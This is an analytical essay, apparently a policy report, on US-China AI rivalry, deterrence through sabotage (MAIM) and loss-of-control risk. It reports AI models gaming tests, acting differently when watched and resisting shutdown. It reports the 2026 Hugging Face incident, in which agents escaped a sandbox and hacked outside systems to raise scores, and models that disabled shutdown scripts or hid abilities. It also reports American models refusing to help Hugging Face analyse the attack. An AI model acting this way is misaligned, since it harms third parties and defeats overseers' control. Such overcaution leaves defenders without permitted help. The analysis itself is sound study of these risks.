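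Chinese AI developers have much less money to spend on superintelligence than American ones. Z.ai had raised about $2 billion by the spring of 2026, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says that Chinese developers are racing instead for efficiency, adoption and AI in physical machines. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* makes the same argument. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks this approach suits a country with few advanced chips and many factories.

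Several prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, believe a true AGI must have a body and act in the physical world. If they are right, a Chinese path to AGI could look a lot like ordinary industrial policy, with robots learning from factory data. Kuiken's commission has warned that China's industrial robots produce plenty of high-quality data of this kind, which could also help with military robots. American analysts who look only for giant data centers might miss this path.

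### Is China racing?

The best-known argument that the US and China are not racing for lasting dominance comes from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk. In an essay quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he writes that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win", and he thinks there is only one. He calls the story of such a race a dangerous fiction, "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

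In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, a 2025 article in The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke report that most of Beijing's influential advisers do not expect AGI soon and consider today's methods promising but probably inadequate for reaching it. China's top leaders have not made AGI a national target, and it is unclear whether they even want it. When Chinese models began to match Western ones in 2024, the government promoted adoption rather than starting anything like a Manhattan Project. It also promised private companies stronger legal protection, which suggests that it was not preparing for a state takeover of AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke conclude that there is a race to AGI, but that it is among American companies.

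Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, agree that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They add that they are judging how China talks and behaves "at any rate in public". Their conclusion is less independent than it looks, because they draw on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work, and the writer of the Transformer article is one of his co-authors. But Chan, Ng and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace also see a government mainly interested in using AI for its economic, political and social goals.

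Drawing on Kuiken's warning about surprise, a skeptic might answer that a government planning to overtake its rival in secret would publish much the same documents as one with no such plan. The Manhattan Project did not appear in any public American budget. Beijing also shows some signs of growing caution. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States for security reasons, and a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan in investment.

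If Chinese models are only four to eight months behind American ones, the Chinese government may not need a national AGI program, because a private company could build AGI and officials could then take over its work. The House committee's report has annexes on state support for Chinese AI developers and on Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyber force. Triolo, by contrast, wrote in 2025 that the companies building China's most advanced models had little or no connection to the military.

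Chinese policy may also have changed faster than the research on it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote before the Five-Year Plan mentioned general AI and before Kimi K3 came out. The American evidence of faster AI research, which might alarm Beijing more than any speech by Trump, mostly dates from November 2026. Xi could have changed his mind since the summer without saying so.

These are good reasons for doubt, but they do not show that there is a race. Fast progress demonstrates ability, but it is only weak evidence of intent, since Moonshot would want a better model than Alibaba's even if nobody in government cared about AGI. The House committee itself says that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A country that advances by copying can stay close behind, but it would have trouble making the sudden leap that Kuiken fears. A secret effort on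 the scale of the leading American companies would also need an enormous number of chips, which China is short of. Transformer found no concerted move by the Chinese government to centralize computing power.

The official plans are direct evidence of what Beijing tells its ministries and companies to do, and local officials act on them. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that China had no state-led sprint to AGI in 2025 is therefore well supported. But he and everyone else in this debate can only infer what Xi privately believes about superintelligence. The public record does not settle the much stronger claim that Beijing is unafraid of an American superintelligence.

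### How a mistaken belief could start a race

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that several Manhattan Project scientists later came to believe that inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress had caused much of the rush to build the atomic bomb. It also cites evidence that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese AI.

A mistake like this can grow when analysts misread defensive moves. Suppose American analysts think there is a 50 percent chance that China is racing to superintelligence, and then China builds a huge chip plant. Suppose also that there was a 90 percent chance of China building the plant if it was racing, and an 80 percent chance if it only feared an embargo. The analysts should then raise their estimate from 50 to about 53 percent. But if they overlook the fear of an embargo and assume that a China that wasn't racing had only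 a 10 percent chance of building the plant, they will raise their estimate to 90 percent.

Washington might then tighten its chip controls, which would give China an even stronger reason to build plants whether or not it was racing. Each new plant would be weaker evidence of a race than the last, yet Washington would see it as further confirmation. Chinese leaders could make the same error by reading the controls as preparation for American dominance. They might conclude that the Americans know something about superintelligence and start the national project that Washington had feared.

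The early steps have happened. The United States introduced export controls in October 2022 and tightened them repeatedly, and Beijing responded by restricting critical minerals and pushing for domestic chips. Asia Times describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that more curbs will only speed up China's self-sufficiency. The last step, a Chinese decision to race for superintelligence, is so far a prediction. Triolo already calls the race a self-fulfilling prophecy, while Rendall and colleagues say more cautiously that the United States could "goad Beijing into a contest".

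American race talk can also weaken people in China who would argue for restraint. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House released its AI action plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made it very hard for anyone in China to advocate safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it describes a way for the belief to spread that doesn't depend on chips.

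Supporters of racing can reply that China would race anyway once AGI looked close, so American restraint would only waste a lead. If they are right, the United States would suffer badly for assuming that China was not racing, but if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, it could also suffer badly for assuming that China was. Better intelligence would help in either case, and *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests tracking chip smuggling, the work of individual researchers and the electricity use of Chinese data centers. A sudden concentration of chips in one place, or an order to companies to stop releasing their models, would be much stronger evidence of a race than speeches about leading the world. Electricity records inside China would not cover the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

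## What might a state do if its rival seemed about to win?

If Washington or Beijing got convincing evidence that the other was months away from superintelligence, it could try to catch up, steal the rival's work or offer a deal. It could also launch a preventive attack to stop the rival from becoming stronger later. Such an attack can look reasonable even to a government that would much rather bargain.

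### Why a promise may not be enough

James Fearon, the political scientist who doubts that AI could disarm a nuclear power, explained in his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* why a shift in power can lead to war. War destroys lives and wealth, so there is usually some settlement that would leave both sides better off than fighting. But if one side is about to grow much stronger, it can offer generous terms today and nothing will make it keep them once it has the upper hand. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

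Suppose everything in dispute is worth 1. The declining state has a 50 percent chance of winning a war today, but only a 10 percent chance after its rival's breakthrough. War does 0.2 worth of damage to each side, so fighting now is worth 0.5 minus 0.2, or 0.3, to each. If the balance of power stayed the same, both sides would prefer any split that gave each more than 0.3, such as an even one, to war.

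After the breakthrough, a war would be worth minus 0.1 to the declining state, so it would rather give up everything than fight. Its rival would know this and have no need to offer it anything. Waiting may therefore be worth nothing, so the declining state does better by fighting now.

| Declining state's choice | If war costs 0.2 | If war costs 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fight now | 0.3 | -0.1 |
| Wait, then fight | -0.1 | -0.5 |
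| Wait, then give in | 0 | 0 |

This assumes that power shifts too fast for the rising state to make up for it with concessions beforehand. Suppose the dispute is over benefits that arrive evenly for 20 years, and that fighting now is worth 30 percent of them, or six years' worth, to its rival. If the rising state needed ten years to pull ahead, it could prevent a war by handing over all the benefits for a little more than six years. If it will pull ahead in one year, it can hand over only one year's worth first, which is far too little. This makes an intelligence explosion more dangerous than ordinary economic growth.

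Nuclear weapons change the result by making war more damaging. If the damage is 0.6, fighting now is worth minus 0.1, so giving in, which is worth zero, is better. But giving in is worth zero only if the state loses nothing beyond what is in dispute. A government that expected to lose power altogether, or feared for its people's lives, might consider giving in much worse than minus 0.1, and could then prefer even a nuclear war.

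How much a state would lose by giving in depends on what the winner does next. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a December 2025 review of this debate, Delaney points out that a dominant United States might leave China alone because subduing it would not be worth it. But Beijing could not count on that, even if Washington promised it, because other states could do little to punish a dominant power for breaking its word. American statements may not reassure Beijing either. Katzke and Futerman note that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", leading to an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, so a Communist government could easily read this as a plan for its own end.

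Delaney suggests one way to make a promise binding. The United States could build its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to create a new AI without this safeguard. Delaney doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit on itself. An AI able to stop its makers from replacing it would also be hard to correct if it had other faults, so a measure that eased China's fear of domination could make a loss of control more likely.

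A state could also try something short of war. Katzke and Futerman argue that a government might risk a limited attack, expecting its rival to avoid nuclear escalation. In an invented example, sabotage has a 40 percent chance of preserving today's balance, worth 0.5 to the declining state, and a 10 percent chance of setting off a nuclear war, worth -0.6. The sabotage is then worth 0.2 minus 0.06, or 0.14, which is better than giving in, and it stays better until the chance of nuclear war reaches one in three. The example helps explain why much of the debate is about sabotage.

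### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang think this temptation could create stability. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argued that any great power that saw a rival using AI to seek dominance would threaten to sabotage the rival's project, and that the rival would hold back if it took the threat seriously. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

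MAIM addresses both fears in the US-China contest. A state has reason to stop a foreign project that might succeed, and also one that its makers might lose control of.

The threatened sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would begin with covert interference in its rival's AI development, then move to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centers. Further escalation would mean wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting small would give the rival several chances to back down and show it what the state objected to.

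Deterrence could only work if each government could see roughly what the other's developers were doing and could sabotage their facilities. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) says both are possible today because most AI companies have lax security, their largest data centers are hard to put underground, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The governments would also have to tell each other which projects they would not tolerate, and avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that the other side saw it as a drastic escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that inspections would eventually supplement spying and sabotage.

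MAIM only loosely resembles nuclear deterrence. As Jason Ross Arnold points out in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a nuclear power threatens to strike back after an attack, whereas a state following MAIM would act first. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two systems differ and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. But the United States and China, unlike Iran, could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

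### Knowing when to act

Michael Mazarr of RAND and his colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller had already criticized MAIM in 2025. One of their main objections was that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem" in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. If the United States moves toward superintelligence in small steps, China may never find one that justifies an attack.

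David Abecassis gives his own views in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argues that AI models tend to improve at many things at once. A company that trains a model to program better for its customers probably also makes it better at AI research. A rival therefore cannot easily forbid the dangerous skill and allow the useful one. Developers themselves struggle to predict what a new model will be able to do, and foreign spies would find it harder still.

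Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does have a usable red line: a state should act if a huge number of AIs in a rival country are designing the next generation of AI without human researchers. They say most projections give months to years between that point and superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that a vague threat can still work. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. The generals haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid.

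The evidence from 2026 favors the critics on this point. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could only roughly estimate how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would usually see much less. A vague threat is also more workable for the power grid than for AI research, because everyone would notice an outage. The share of AI research done by AI can rise gradually from 80 to 99 percent without anyone outside the company noticing.

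Inspections would help, but Abecassis considers the argument for them under MAIM circular. A state would use the threat of sabotage to make its rival accept inspections, yet without inspections it could not tell when to carry out the threat. He would set the red line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers, which are easier to observe from abroad. Countries would then have to delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

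### Would sabotage work?

Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a project without ending it. Developers can restore an earlier version of a damaged model, and AI hardware is spread among many sites and owners. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. In tabletop exercises he has watched, teams playing the American and Chinese governments often sabotaged each other in secret, and both carried on, but more slowly. He admits that the sample of exercises is small.

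Mazarr and his RAND colleagues think neither country could carry out a physical campaign against the other. Each homeland has hundreds of AI-related targets, and the researchers argue that neither side could hit them all without nuclear weapons.

A delay could still matter a great deal because Chinese models are only months behind. A six-month setback for American companies might let Chinese companies catch up, but only if the Chinese companies could keep working undisturbed. The United States would have a strong reason to sabotage them in return, and if both sides lost six months, the gap would be the same as before. Delaney thinks China would probably have to accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown.

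Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also doubt that the threat would deter anyone. A state that gave up its project in response would lose about as much as it would in an attack, so it might as well continue and hope the threat is a bluff. It would also have a reason to hurry, because a superintelligence might let it block the attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival. The rival might switch to a less alarming method, such as keeping people in charge of the research, and it would have to spend money on defenses. If it ignored every warning, other states would at least know its intentions. This is a good answer if the rival wants better AI and is flexible about how to get it, but it is less convincing if the rival believes it must win or be conquered. MAIM's own account of superintelligence gives leaders a reason to believe this.

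The attacker has its own reasons to hesitate. The first Trump administration said in 2018 that it might respond to a damaging enough cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Wildeford and Delaney say that China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. If so, American leaders could ignore the threat of sabotage.

The most serious objection is that MAIM could start the war it aims to prevent. Each government would watch the other's AI work with near paranoia and might attack because of a misunderstanding. The RAND critics called this a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that clear threats and regular talks would reduce the danger. They are right that the fear exists without MAIM. But a government that has publicly threatened to act may also feel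 pressure to attack on weak evidence to protect its reputation.

MAIM also conflicts with ordinary security. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might want the United States to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see into its projects and disrupt them without missiles. Weaker security would also make it easier for criminals to steal a model, and perhaps for a model to escape.

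### Resilience as an alternative

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each keeps up with the other in AI and watches it closely. The most important part of his plan is resilience, which includes stronger cybersecurity, spare capacity and AI facilities that are harder to find and destroy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want the United States to prepare to withstand whatever happens on the way to AGI instead of trying to win or slow the race.

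Most of these measures would be useful even if Beijing is not racing, because they would also protect against criminals and accidents. Mazarr is confident that they would be enough because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, with faster progress in some fields than in others and no single moment when one side can impose its will. If progress is that gradual, concessions can keep pace with it, and the commitment problem mostly disappears.

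The plan has a weakness if progress is sudden. A state might hide and fortify its data centers to survive an attack, but it would take the same steps to prepare for an undisturbed sprint to superintelligence. Its rival might then attack before the work is finished. A promise not to attack would not help much, since it would be easiest to break when the stakes were highest.

### How likely is an attack?

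Delaney has put rough numbers on the argument for MAIM, starting with a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that it would do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months, and, if it did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM correctly describes what will happen.

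More worryingly, the same figures imply a chance of about 17 percent (0.7 times 0.6 times 0.4) that China acts and the United States does not back down. That includes outcomes short of war, such as a Chinese cyberattack whose damage the United States puts up with. The numbers are Delaney's personal judgments, and they depend on one another, since China would be less likely to act if it expected a strong American response.

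In their working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the conditions that make preventive war more or less tempting and applied them to AGI. In a version titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, they considered three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low. They also found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to stop a rival from getting one.

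If American companies built AGI first, the greater danger might be an American attack on a Chinese project that was about to catch up. In most of the MAIM debate, the country that is behind attacks the leader. One plausible reason the leader might attack instead is that it would know from experience what AGI could do, while the country behind would be risking war over a forecast. The leader might also have already used AGI to improve its weapons and defenses.

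Rendall and colleagues also see reasons to doubt that either power would attack. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and political leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. It is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another for running data centers. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might do so again if its rival's best AI systems were clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

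Leaders' ignorance of how powerful AI might become therefore offers some protection against an attack, though it is unreliable. The newsletter Import AI describes a dilemma for people who advise governments. Politicians who understand AI's potential power could prepare for it, but they might also become more willing to attack. Rendall and colleagues add that politicians who dismiss superintelligence may underestimate the danger of losing control of it.

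Katzke and Futerman argue that a state could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, did not know about the project or thought they could win the race. They think the project would probably be too large to keep secret. For now, the risk of war seems low mainly because Beijing either does not expect a sudden American breakthrough or thinks it can keep up. Mazarr also writes that Chinese experts do not see a moment of strategic defeat approaching. These expectations could change much faster than the number of missiles or data centers.

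### Taiwan

Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

US export controls make Taiwan's chip plants more valuable to the United States than to China, because Chinese companies cannot legally buy the best chips. If a blockade or war stopped production, both countries would suffer, but American AI companies would lose more of their future supply. A Chinese government that feared an American superintelligence would therefore have one more reason to act against Taiwan.

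An attack on Taiwan, though, would be a slow way to stop superintelligence. Chips already installed in American data centers would keep running. If an intelligence explosion needed only those chips, closing Taiwan's chip plants would come too late, so an attack makes more sense in a long race than against a sudden breakthrough. It could also bring China into a war with the United States, a risk that makes sabotage look more attractive.

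A war over Taiwan could also begin for reasons unrelated to AI and later come to involve it. Delaney points out that Chinese attacks on AI facilities in the United States would seem less outlandish once the two countries were fighting. Each side might also fear that the other would use the war as cover to finish a superintelligence. Data centers that both governments had treated as civilian property in peacetime could quickly become targets.

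### When an accident looks like an attack

If an AI system escaped from its makers and broke into foreign computers, the break-in would look like a cyberattack to its victims. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could copy another country's coding style and methods, leading investigators to blame the wrong government. If the AI were acting on its own, there might be no operator to blame.

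If the OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during testing had got into a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials would have found an American AI inside critical infrastructure. They would have had to guess whether anyone had sent it, perhaps while trying to prevent a blackout.

MAIM would make it harder to tell sabotage from an ordinary fault, because its first steps are covert and a saboteur would often want the damage to look accidental. If a large training run failed, a government that expected sabotage might suspect its rival even if engineers suspected a bug. If the government retaliated and the cause was a bug, the rival would see an unprovoked attack.

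Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects that damaging AI incidents may become persistent as more autonomous systems come into use. Even very good investigators would then make some mistakes. If there were 30 serious cross-border incidents a year, and investigators had a 98 percent chance of correctly identifying each one as an accident, the chance of at least one error in a given year would be 45 percent. Most errors would probably lead to nothing worse than an angry statement, but an error during a Taiwan crisis could be much more dangerous.

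Rendall and colleagues add that leaders in a crisis might have to decide quickly from huge streams of AI-generated data, some of which a third party could have faked. Washington and Moscow spent decades developing procedures for nuclear crises, but nothing comparable exists for highly advanced AI. The planned incident channel would let one government warn the other quickly, but a government that had launched an attack could also use it to claim there had been an accident. A warning would be easier to believe if it came before the other side had noticed any damage.

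## How real is the danger of losing control, and do both governments accept it?

An incident channel is only worth having if AI systems might escape their makers' control. There is now good evidence that AI systems sometimes break rules to reach a goal. The evidence that people could permanently lose the ability to stop them is much weaker, and specialists still disagree about it.

### Why an AI might pursue the wrong aim

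Developers shape a modern AI's goals through training instead of writing them in code. In reinforcement learning, they reward a model for doing well at a task, and the reward stands in for what they want. Suppose a company wants working software and rewards a model whenever its code passes a set of tests. A model that tampers with the tests earns the same reward as one that writes working code.

Training also shapes what a model does without showing developers why. A model may report its mistakes because it has learned to be honest or because it has learned that testers check. Both kinds of model would look the same in testing but might behave very differently once nobody was checking. Rendall and colleagues note that the most advanced models can often tell when developers are testing them and sometimes adjust their behavior. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence of how a model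 will behave outside testing.

An AI could resist correction without malice or even consciousness. A system can pursue almost any goal better if it stays switched on and has plenty of money and computing power, so a capable planner has a reason to avoid shutdown. A weak system could do little to prevent it, but a much stronger one might copy itself onto other computers or talk its operators into leaving it running. Rendall and colleagues think people could stop a determined AI only before it became superintelligent. They also see a security dilemma in which people might rush to shut down an AI they feared, and the AI, expecting this, might act first.

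### How likely do experts think it is?

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, 40 percent saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI, superintelligent or not, would emerge by 2043, according to Rendall and colleagues.

People might catch such a system in time, so the survey result is not a forecast of disaster. A researcher who gave power-seeking AI a 50 percent chance, and thought people had a 90 percent chance of stopping it, would put the chance of losing control at 5 percent. The survey is also three years old, and its respondents had seen nothing like the agents of 2026.

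More recent opinion comes mostly from people who chose to speak up. In 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter warning that progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control AI, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. The signatories may know about systems that outsiders have never seen. But their signatures don't show how likely they think a loss of control is, or what colleagues who did not sign believe.

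Xiao explains that the International AI Safety Report, a research review by scientists from many countries, sorts the risks of frontier AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Loss of control fits best under malfunctions. Xiao thinks misuse by criminals and terrorists offers the clearest opportunity for early US-China cooperation, so the two governments could work together on AI safety for some time without addressing loss of control.

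Some sceptics expect an intelligent enough AI to work out what is right and do it. Rendall and colleagues answer that philosophers dispute whether intelligence leads to moral insight, and that an AI could understand morality and still ignore it. James Fearon, who doubts that AI could disarm a nuclear power, asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that something can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. That is a fair reply to people who dismiss the danger outright, but it gives no reason to think the danger is large.

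Other sceptics argue that developers would notice a misbehaving AI early and retrain it or switch it off. Experts disagree about this too. Researchers have caught current models deceiving people, which is some evidence that people can detect deception, but nobody can tell how many cases they missed.

Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Evidence from 2026, most of it about one event, has made the early steps of the argument for this risk much more convincing.

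### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The models were looking for information that would improve their scores on a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and said that no customer data was compromised, according to ChinaTechNews' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026). OpenAI paused part of its testing infrastructure and added safeguards.

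An outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, found that around 1,200 agents had worked together to try to cheat on the test and that around 700 had joined the attack, according to Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. An internal OpenAI team had seen an agent doing something similar in late May, and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach.

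OpenAI at first treated the intrusion mainly as a security problem. It later concluded, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, that its models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks" and that a highly capable research model it had never released was mainly responsible. It still considers the intrusion the most severe act of this kind by any of its models.

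This resembles the example of the model that tampers with its tests. The agents wanted a better score and used a route their developers had tried to block. They do not seem to have sought power, and OpenAI could still pause its tests and change its safeguards. The incident is therefore strong evidence that capable models can pursue a goal in harmful ways, but weak evidence that people would be unable to stop them. However, the missed warnings count against the sceptics' hope that developers would notice trouble early.

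Anthropic also disclosed in July that its internal models had hacked third-party sites. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused training on new models and largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress. In August, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports.

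Commentators in both countries were soon arguing about which kind of AI is safer. Hugging Face had wanted to analyze the attack with leading American models, but the models refused because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so it used Z.ai's open-weight model, GLM-5.2. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), summarizing Reuters, describes American fears that such restrictions could drive customers to Chinese companies. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, complained that American labs were building in silos (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face CEO*).

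Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute said the incident had exposed structural flaws in America's closed approach, according to the Global Times article *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026). In the same article, Liu Dian of Fudan University called for the two countries to jointly monitor and respond to risks. Wei (2026) argued in the South China Morning Post article *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* that closed models are not inherently safer. Wei's headline credits the Chinese model with stopping the attack, but Hugging Face described using it to study the intrusion.

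The Chinese commentators have a point about defense, because the American restrictions hindered the victim. But an attacker can use an open-weight model as easily as a defender can.

Some Americans drew a different lesson. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a security research center at Georgetown University, called the attack "by far the most visceral evidence" of what losing control could look like. She thinks the United States could influence China by being honest about what it has observed and how it is responding. The Center for American Progress suggested opening the September talks with a technical briefing on the incident, followed by questions from the Chinese side. Several state attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI, and some members of Congress demanded hearings.

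### What Beijing has put in writing

The Chinese government acknowledged the danger in September 2024, in an AI safety framework that experts drew up under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. They wrote that future AI might obtain resources, replicate itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. In version 2.0, a year later, they added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a new principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control".

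Version 2.0 of the framework also calls for people to keep the final say at critical stages, with circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). An expert commentary on the regulator's website tied the framework to national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity, China Daily (2025) reported.

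The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, came out on September 14 at the opening of the country's annual Cybersecurity Week. In the preface, the committee sees signs that AI is starting to improve itself at an accelerating rate, and it calls for vigilance in case the speed and direction of progress exceed what humans can foresee and control. The committee also describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers and broke into real outside systems to raise their test scores. The last example closely resembles the Hugging Face incident, although the committee names no company.

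Sheehan and Singer doubt that Beijing is writing all this for foreign readers. The drafters of 2.0 included many of China's leading technical organizations and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, and the regulator released it at a domestic event, not at the United Nations a week later. The first version had led to Chinese technical standards within months. These are good signs that the drafters meant 2.0 as guidance for Chinese officials and developers.

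But the framework is not binding, and its version 2.0 listed loss of control among nearly thirty risks. In version 3.0, TC260 calls innovation and development the first priority and lists other countries' export controls among the safety risks of AI. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. A government can hold that view, prepare for accidents and still see no reason to slow down. When Anthropic called for a slower pace in September, the Global Times attacked the idea as a "Cold War" tactic.

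China's May 2026 guidelines on AI agents call on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior, and they name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Users are to have the final say over an agent's decisions. The Straits Times notes that Chinese standards also allow developers to hire outside safety assessors, but that Beijing, unlike Anthropic, has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies.

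At the White House on September 24, 2026, Xi said the United States and China could and should keep AI's development "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). He had used almost the same words in Shanghai in July.

Beijing also has a selfish reason to worry, because a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten Communist Party rule, as the Center for American Progress points out. The Center thinks the party probably fears an American company's rushed release more than anything a Chinese company might build. That is a guess about private beliefs, and the closest public evidence is a September article by Chen Yixin, China's state security minister. Chen warned that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical infrastructure. An American hacker using one of those models could also do that damage, so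 the warning does not show that Chen fears runaway AI.

### What Washington has said and done

The Trump administration treats AI safety as part of national security, and issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum on it in June 2026. According to Xiao's summary, the main concerns are cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, military uses and malicious use of advanced AI, and the methods include testing frontier models and working closely with companies. Those tests could reveal a model that resists correction, but most of the listed concerns are about what people might do with AI, and none is explicitly loss of control.

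Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Washington's choice to lead its side of the AI talks, has a similar focus. In late August, he previewed an agenda on keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. On September 8, he rejected a pause, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His reason concerns China's behavior and doesn't show how dangerous he thinks AI is. It suggests that a credible Chinese offer to pause might change his answer, though he did not say so.

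Trump has been more dismissive. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September he called fears about AI a hoax and told the United Nations that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control the technology. Hours before meeting Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave "Super Intelligence" "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Department of Justice). But according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting, he said that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. The White House had not published its own account by the next morning.

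American actions have been stricter than the president's words. The government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and it had OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress calls this a secret, de facto licensing system and notes that it exempts Chinese open-weight models.

Beijing formally accepts that people could lose control of AI. Washington says much less about the danger but has held back particular models. Neither government has said publicly that it would give up a lead to prevent a loss of control, which would be stronger evidence that it takes the risk seriously.

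### What does each government mean by "control"?

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reframing AI loss of control* that academics, AI companies and governments all now discuss loss of control. These groups do not always mean the same thing by the term.

In Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), the military law specialist Li Qiang found no established definition of loss of control in Chinese writing on AI. Li proposed that control is lost when either a system fails to follow human-intended objectives or people can't effectively oversee it and intervene. The first condition alone would cover many ordinary malfunctions, and might even include a delivery robot taking a wrong turn. The Hugging Face incident plainly qualifies under Li's definition but barely counts under a narrower one that requires both conditions.

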